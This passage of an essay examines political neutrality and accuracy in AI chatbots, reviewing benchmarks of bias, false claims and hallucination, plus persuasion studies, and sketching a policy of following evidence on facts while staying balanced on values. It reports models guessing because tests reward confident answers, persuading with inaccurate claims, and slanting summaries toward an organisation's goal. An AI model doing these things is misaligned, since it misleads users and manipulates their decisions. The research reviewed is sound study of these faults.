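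The AI judge was too quick to call factual claims false. But a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and found that in 60 per cent of them the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. For instance, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

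### Neutral answers and true answers

Wilde and colleagues used the judges to mark four leading models in May 2026. The last column of the table covers only the answers that failed the neutrality test and had a clear political direction.

| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claims | False claims as a share of all claims | Direction of lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 4.30% | 12.7 left for each 1 right |
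| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 3.07% | 4.9 left for each 1 right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 0.85% | 15.5 left for each 1 right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 3.62% | 4.2 right for each 1 left |

A model can evidently do well on factual accuracy and badly on neutrality, or the reverse. GPT-5.5 made far fewer false claims than its rivals but failed the neutrality test a quarter of the time. Claude was neutral more often, but about two in five of its answers contained a false claim.

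That last figure sounds worse than it is. Claude's answers contained seventeen factual claims on average, so even a small error rate per claim put at least one error in many answers. Gemini's contained about eleven, so it had fewer chances to make an error. The judge also rejected some true claims, which matters more when nearly all the claims are true. If it wrongly rejected 3 claims in every 100, a model that never made a mistake would still appear to have an error rate of 3 per cent.

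The choice of judges may also have affected the rankings. OpenAI's models judged the factual claims, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first. A Claude model judged neutrality, and Claude came a close second. Wilde and colleagues chose each judge for its agreement with experts, so this may be a coincidence, but the rankings would be more convincing if they held up with the judges swapped.

### Guessing when the facts are missing

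All four models could search the web and had instructions to say when they were uncertain. They still made false claims, but we cannot tell how many were guesses and how many came from bad sources. To measure guessing, a researcher has to ask questions that the models cannot look up and count how often they answer that they don't know.

OpenAI published such figures for two of its models in 2025, with the paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" by Adam Kalai and three colleagues. On a test of obscure facts, the older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. The older model therefore guessed on 99 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly, and the newer one on a third.

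The older model would have ranked first if only correct answers counted. Kalai and his colleagues argue that models guess because developers train them to do well on tests, most of which give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the argument applies to any model whose developers judge it by such tests.

Guessing would be a serious fault in a model that people consult about moral disputes, because often nobody knows the answer to a factual question. Ruth's vote, for example, depends on how many murders each execution prevents. A confident answer of eighteen, or zero, would in effect decide her vote, even if it came with no opinion on the death penalty itself.

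### The developers' own tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published results in 2025 from tests of political bias in their models. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model then scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure would be low for almost any model, because most people were not asking about politics.

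Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally good. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 per cent for xAI's Grok 4, 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. When Meta announced Llama 4, it had emphasised how rarely the model refused political questions, with refusals on debated topics down from 7 per cent in an earlier model to below 2 per cent.

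Stray and colleagues criticize the companies' tests for considering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, leaving out human raters, and never rigorously defining "bias" or "neutral". They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, which seems a little unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts, and other researchers have used them. Wilde and colleagues add that OpenAI drew some of its criteria from the models' own answers, so its test may miss faults that all the models share.

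A high score on any of the three companies' tests supports a claim about equal treatment but not about accuracy, because two essays can be equally well written and equally wrong. The tests are still useful, since a model that helps one party's supporters more than the other's has a fault whatever the facts are.

### Looking neutral by saying nothing

A model can also treat both sides equally by giving unhelpful answers to both. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pair of measures to detect this. The researchers gave models matching requests to praise and to criticize subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan.

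When asked to attack Christianity, for example, GPT-5.5 produced a long critique under headings such as colonialism, patriarchy and moral hypocrisy. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter criticism of particular laws and movements, with reminders that Muslims are diverse. Either answer might be defensible by itself, and the difference in treatment is visible only when the two are compared.

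One measure, sentiment consistency, scores how similar the paired answers are in tone and framing. A model that hedges everything does well on it. The other, helpfulness consistency, scores how fully the answers do what the user asked. A model that adopts whatever slant the user suggests does well on this one, but its tone will differ between the two sides. A good model has to do well on both measures.

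Despite its name, the second measure cannot by itself show that a model is equally helpful to both sides. The judge scores each answer separately and Phan and colleagues average the results, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score 50 per cent, the same as a model that helped both sides only halfway. The measure does detect evasive answers reasonably well.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
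|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The scores for sentiment are far below those that earlier Gemini and GPT models received in Anthropic's test, probably because the tests differ and not because the models became more biased. Phan and colleagues asked for open praise and attacks, and their judge looked for 38 specific techniques of slanted writing. Companies that advertise a model as even-handed and critics who call it biased can therefore each find a respectable test to cite.

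The last two rows show the effect of training. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts, half for each measure. On the sentiment prompts, they multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so a balanced but useless answer scored zero. The trained model beat every leading model they tested on both measures. In a separate test of trade-offs between lives, the original model had put a lower value on the lives of every non-white racial group than on those of white people, and the gaps narrowed after training.

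Equal treatment is plainly right when the question is how much a person's life is worth, but less clearly right when the two sides differ in their evidence. The training gave the most reward to answers midway between a left-leaning example and a right-leaning one. That makes sense for tone, and Phan and colleagues point out that a person can hold a strong view without being biased. But if one example says that executions prevent no murders and the other says that each prevents eighteen, an answer halfway between them has no more evidence behind it than either. Anyone who uses this method on mixed disputes will need to avoid rewarding balance in the factual claims.

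### Does training for truth produce a political lean?

In "On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models" (2024), Suyash Fulay and his colleagues found that training a model to be truthful may not be enough to avoid this problem. They studied reward models, which developers use during training to score a language model's answers. They trained several to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday and scientific facts such as the location of the British Museum. They then had these models score more than 13,000 pairs of political statements, each with one from the left and one from the right.

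The reward models tended to score left-leaning statements higher, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. It was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and trade unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Reward models trained in the usual way, on people's preferences between answers, also leaned left. Fulay and his colleagues checked the training data for political content and for quirks of style that might have revealed the right answers, but neither seemed to explain the result.

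If the left is right about more of the facts, that could partly explain the scores on climate, where many political statements rest on a scientific claim. It would not explain why "The government should heavily subsidise health care" also scored higher than its conservative counterpart. Facts about museums and chemistry don't make that statement true, and by Hume's argument no purely factual premises could. The reward models had learned to score truth and were applying the same score to value judgments, possibly because the underlying language models had already learned to associate truth with certain value judgments from their initial training text.

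The results from Wilde and colleagues allow a rough check on whether truthfulness and a left lean still go together. GPT-5.5 had the fewest false claims and leaned furthest left, while Grok leaned right and had the most answers with a false claim. Fulay's findings might lead us to expect both results. Claude does not fit, because it leaned left almost as heavily as GPT-5.5 but had the highest share of false claims. Gemini was the second most accurate and had the mildest lean of the three that leaned left. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and their developers trained them in many different ways. Still, GPT-5.5's combination of few false claims and a strong lean shows that a developer can get most of the facts right and still have to deal with the model's values.

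## Can an AI follow the evidence and stay balanced only on what remains?

Under the split policy, an AI system should get the facts right and treat people with different values fairly. It should report the evidence even if one side dislikes it, and leave the choice between values to the user.

Suppose Nadia would accept one extra death for every fifty people spared a drug conviction, and she asks a chatbot whether Oregon was right to decriminalise drugs. Under the split policy, the chatbot tells her that some researchers estimate about 400 extra deaths a year and others find no increase. It explains why they disagree and that her answer depends on who is right, but it doesn't tell her that her ratio is wrong.

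If a chatbot balanced everything, it would treat the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003 as one perspective among several. The policy avoids this without requiring the chatbot to give a verdict on everything, which would mean deciding how much a guilty murderer's life is worth and giving the same answer to millions of people who had never agreed to it.

Another good reason to treat facts and values differently is that a model trained on the deterrence studies can report them better than almost any voter, but has no comparable advantage in judging what murderers deserve. Voters therefore gain by relying on it for the evidence, but not in the same way for the moral judgment. Emotivists can accept this because they think there is no fact about desert for the model to report. Realists can accept it too, because there may be a moral truth about desert that no AI company has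 found.

### The artificial moral adviser

The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed something similar before chatbots became common. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* describes software that would gather facts and apply the user's own values to them. For example, it would check where restaurants buy their meat and recommend one to someone who cares about animals but has no time to find out. If users could not state their principles, it would ask them about particular cases and work out rules from their answers.

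Giubilini and Savulescu adapted the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how an ideal observer would react to them. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and has no personal stake. The artificial adviser differs because its advice is conditional. Its recommendation of a restaurant means that the user ought to go there if the user holds certain principles.

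The user's values also determine which facts the adviser looks up. Ruth's adviser would study deterrence, while Daniel's would ignore it and study wrongful convictions. This saves effort, but it could keep people from learning things that might change their values. A man who has never thought about how prisoners suffer will not list their suffering among his concerns, so his adviser may never mention it. Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this worry by proposing that the adviser could suggest moral criteria the user had not considered. Its advice might also surprise people into revising their principles. A utilitarian told to give away most of his income might decide that utilitarianism is too demanding.

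The split policy is more modest because the system can stop before it gives advice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars want artificial advisers to help people reflect, not to act as moral authorities. Giubilini and Savulescu, who reject moral relativism, were more ambitious and hoped that the adviser might eventually also become a "persuader".

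### Who decides which claims are factual?

Someone has to sort claims into factual and evaluative ones before a system can apply the policy, and people are bad at this. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 survey that asked Americans to sort twelve statements into facts and opinions. They count a statement as one of fact if evidence could prove or disprove it, so it may be false. Random mistakes and mistakes that reflected partisan bias were both more common than right answers. Mondak told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people "disagree on the more fundamental matter of what facts are".

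Some of those people may have been cheering for their party instead of making honest mistakes. Graham and Yair found in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* that allowing for this makes people look less partisan but no better at the task.

An AI system might do better than the average American at telling factual questions from value questions, but some questions are both. If a user asks whether Portugal's drug policy has worked, for example, the system should address the two parts separately. After the law changed in 2001, fewer drug users died and more entered treatment, though nobody can tell how much of this the change caused. Whether the policy worked also depends on what it was for. The results may satisfy someone who wanted to save lives, but they won't satisfy someone who wanted the state to leave drug users alone.

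Other questions, such as whether a brain-dead patient is dead, may be neither factual nor evaluative. The system does not have to settle that either, because the disagreement that remains after considering the evidence can be about the nature of death as well as about values. If the system is unsure how to classify a question, it can consider whether people with opposed values could agree on how to find the answer. If that is also in dispute, it can tell the user.

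This reply works only if users can see how the system has sorted the claims. If a company sorts them in private, a user who would have sorted them differently may never find out that there was anything to dispute.

### Steering with true facts

A chatbot could state only facts and still steer its users by choosing which ones to mention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults on how well 19 language models could change people's political opinions. The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when a model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

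The researchers used another model to check 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81 per cent accurate. But the more persuasive models and strategies tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to argue from facts.

A rule against false claims probably would not make models much less persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are false, so a strictly accurate model might still be very persuasive.

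A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as a person, the systems lost their advantage, including over debaters who had since had extra coaching. These limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

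People were also almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims, which fits the finding of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

All these models had instructions to persuade. An assistant following the split policy would not, but it might work for an organisation with an interest in the user's decision. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about, for example, an insurance plan, and asked for a summary. They then asked again, adding that an organisation wanted people to enrol, buy or approve.

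With that goal, the models still included more than 98 per cent of the facts on each side. But they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and describe facts in more flattering terms. One summary described an $8,900 limit on what a family might have to pay each year as "just $8,900". Someone checking only for errors and omissions would have found little wrong.

False claims are still the more common problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders made false statements in 51 per cent of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37 per cent. Nearly all of the conversations with misleading statements also contained false ones, so a fact-checker would have had grounds to flag them.

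Developers can reduce this kind of steering. When Giannouris and colleagues told two small models not to soften or exaggerate any fact, the slant in their wording fell by nearly two-thirds. Users can also protect themselves to some extent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that AI systems may emphasise one side of an issue.

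A system could use thresholds to choose facts, including a fact only if it might change the vote of someone with a recognisable set of values. On the death penalty, deterrence qualifies because it could sway people like Ruth, and wrongful convictions qualify because they could sway people like Daniel. A long list of further details supporting one side would not qualify.

The rule does not determine which fact should come first, and someone still has to decide whose values to recognise, so the objection has some force. But it applies equally to an answer that gives both sides' arguments and to one that gives a verdict, since each also has to select and order facts.

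### When accuracy looks partisan

If the evidence on an issue favours one party, an accurate chatbot will seem to favour that party too. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines about 1.7 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity. Both were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. The developers' politics are an unlikely explanation, since Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has complained of left-wing bias in AI.

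This does not prove that Republicans post more falsehoods, because users chose which posts to check. The chatbots were also fairly unreliable. On a sample of 100 posts, each chatbot agreed with human fact-checkers a little over half the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. Still, Renault and colleagues point out that earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and ordinary people's ratings found the same pattern.

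A reputation for bias makes a chatbot less useful. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject. Some of these beliefs suit Republicans (tax cuts pay for themselves) and others suit Democrats (rent control is beneficial). The conversations weakened people's beliefs on average, but the effect was 28 per cent smaller for people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Those people also argued back more.

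A developer might therefore be tempted to play down facts that embarrass one party. This would harm that party's supporters by making them less likely to learn that they were mistaken. A better approach would be to show users the evidence so they can check it, and to take special care to be balanced on the questions of value that evidence can't settle. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong about taxes may still notice that it describes their values fairly.

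Developers also need a way to tell accuracy from bias. If a chatbot leans left only because the evidence does, its mistakes should not generally tend to favour the left. If most of its false claims help one party, the evidence cannot fully explain the lean. Accuracy also cannot excuse a lean on questions of value, such as the lean Fulay and colleagues found in their reward models.

### When nobody knows

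The instruction to follow the evidence can still be useful when the evidence is inconclusive, because it rules out averaging conflicting estimates. Suppose one estimate is that each execution prevents eighteen murders and another is that it prevents none. A chatbot that averaged them would report nine, a figure that neither estimate supports, and Ruth would vote to keep the death penalty because of it.

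Following the evidence here means reporting that the studies cannot answer the question. That is also a conclusion about the evidence, and campaigners on both sides may dislike it.

Some questions are also more uncertain than others. The case that Oregon's Measure 110 increased deaths has become stronger since 2024, while the deterrence studies remain uninformative. A chatbot that said "experts disagree" about both would mislead its users. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out standards for neutral answers, warns against treating weakly supported claims as equal to strongly supported ones. In *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how well models report political information, judges record only what a model did, and a separate step determines whether it was a fault given the available evidence.

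A chatbot could also be too cautious and call everything uncertain. Exaggerated doubt often helps whoever wants to leave things as they are, so it is not neutral. The chatbot should report probabilities, as Jeffrey advised, and say when the evidence cannot support even a rough one. Ruth would then know that the true number might be above or below her threshold, and that she has to decide which mistake she would rather risk.

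### Slavery and moral error

So far we have assumed that a system should stay balanced on whatever disagreement remains once the facts are settled, but in some cases that would be indefensible. Imagine two men in 1850 who agree on every fact about a cotton plantation, including how much the enslaved people suffer and how badly they want to be free. One thinks slavery is an outrage, and the other thinks the owner's property rights matter more. They disagree only about values, so the split policy would have a chatbot describe both positions fairly and say no more.

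Defenders of slavery often relied on false claims, such as the claim that enslaved people were content. A chatbot that followed the evidence would have rejected those claims, but evidence alone would not have been enough to answer someone who accepted the facts and still defended slavery.

The fact that a question is about values is not enough to justify balance. There must be a further reason, such as that thoughtful people with nothing to gain still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. This was not true of slavery, since many of its defenders profited from it and few can have seriously imagined being enslaved themselves. Moral realists count self-interest and lack of imagination among the causes of moral error. An emotivist would describe the slaveholder's fault differently but could condemn slavery just as firmly.

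Giubilini and Savulescu would deal with such cases by giving their adviser "moral filters", limits that a panel of moral experts would help set. The adviser would then refuse to help a psychopath follow his principles. But filters can be crude. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the adviser might avoid giving advice about killing people, which, taken literally, would stop it from advising Ruth about capital punishment.

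Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, think that models should answer questions about universal rights directly. To test whether models do, they wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which forbids slavery. GPT-4o answered 65 per cent of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several perspectives on 69 per cent and avoided another 17 per cent. Both models are now out of date, but the results show that a model can balance perspectives even on questions that do not call for it.

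A list of rights helps with slavery today, but no such list existed in 1850, when fifteen American states allowed slavery. A chatbot that followed the prevailing opinion in those states would, at best, have presented abolition as one view among several. Some view that seems reasonable now may look just as bad in a century. Miriam, who thinks the state must never kill a prisoner, might say that support for the death penalty is such a view.

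I don't see a rule that would reliably identify such views in advance, but a balanced chatbot can still raise the strongest objections to each position, report what the people affected say, and point out when someone's principles conflict. In 1850, it could have asked a slaveholder whether he would accept his own children being enslaved. That would have been better than a neutral summary, but treating slavery as an open question would still have been wrong.

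### Neutrality by degrees

A developer who follows the split policy has to decide which facts matter and which moral questions are open, and neither decision is neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, because a moderate answer is still a political position and saying nothing tends to help whoever is already stronger. Developers also cannot remove every bias a model acquires from its training data.

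But Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they describe eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse to answer, offer related information instead, present all reasonable views, or label an answer as biased. Developers can make a model treat all users alike, let it reflect each user's outlook, or publish its known biases. The last method is to have many models with different leanings, so people can choose among them.

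Each method has a drawback. Refusing to answer leaves people uninformed, while presenting every view can make weak claims look as credible as strong ones. The split policy reduces the second problem because it presents several views only on the disagreement that remains after the facts are settled, or when the evidence itself is divided. It can also reflect users' values, as Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser does, without adopting their factual mistakes. The chatbot could help a man who wants less immigration pursue that aim, but it would still correct him if he greatly overestimated the number of immigrants.

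Fact-checking on X suggests what might happen when people can choose between AI models. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while Democrats were much more likely to ask Perplexity. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time, and in 14 per cent of cases one rated it true and the other false. Having chatbots with different values might be useful, but these two also disagreed about the facts.

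### A sample answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should my state abolish the death penalty?" and gives no other information. The table shows one answer that follows the split policy, with a label for each part.

| Part | Answer |
|---|---|
| Known | American courts sometimes sentence innocent people to death. Researchers estimate that about 4 per cent of those sentenced between 1973 and 2004 would have been exonerated if they had all remained under threat of execution for 21 years. Death penalty cases can also be expensive. In Maryland, one that ended in a death sentence cost about $3 million, compared with $1.1 million for an eligible case in which prosecutors did not seek death. |
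| Unknown | Nobody knows whether executions prevent murders, cause them or make no difference. A very large effect looks unlikely, but a small one in either direction is possible. We also don't know how many of the people executed were innocent. |
| Values | People who agree about all this still disagree about whether murderers deserve to die and whether the state may ever kill a prisoner. They also disagree about how bad it is to execute an innocent person, compared with failing to prevent a murder. |
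| Which facts matter to whom | If you think the state must never kill a prisoner, none of these figures should change your mind. If you think murderers deserve to die, the risk of executing innocent people may matter most to you. If you would support executions only because they save lives, the evidence can't tell you whether they do, so you will have to decide what the state should do without knowing. |
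| Missing information | Which state do you live in? If it rarely executes anyone, abolition may affect sentences and costs more than it affects the number of executions. |

All three voters could learn something from this answer without being told how to vote. Miriam could learn that she does not need to read the deterrence studies, Daniel that he should look into wrongful convictions, and Ruth that no study can yet show whether executions meet her threshold.

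The answer is not perfectly neutral. It begins with innocent prisoners, and Daniel might reasonably prefer it to begin with what murderers do to their victims. A developer could vary the order from one user to the next. The answer also leaves out Baldus's finding that Georgia's courts were more likely to impose the death penalty when the victim was white. That finding could change the vote of someone who cares most about equal treatment, so by the rule about thresholds a fuller answer should include it.

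A both-sides answer might be: "Supporters say the death penalty deters murder and gives victims' families justice. Opponents say it doesn't deter anyone and risks killing innocent people. In the end, it depends on your values." This describes both sides accurately, and in Stray and colleagues' experiment people on both sides tended to like balanced answers of this kind. But it leaves out that neither side has good evidence about deterrence. Its last sentence is also wrong about Ruth, whose vote depends on a fact as well as on her values.

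The chatbot might give a verdict such as "Yes, because the risk of executing an innocent person outweighs any benefit." This is shorter and clearer, and it may even be right. But Daniel could accept every fact behind it and still disagree, and he can't tell from the word "outweighs" how much weight the chatbot gave each consideration.

The chatbot could add that it counted a guilty prisoner's death as being as bad as a murder victim's, and an innocent prisoner's as five times as bad. It would also have to say how many murders it assumed an execution prevents. Its verdict would then be conditional advice of the kind Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, and Daniel could replace its moral weights with his own.
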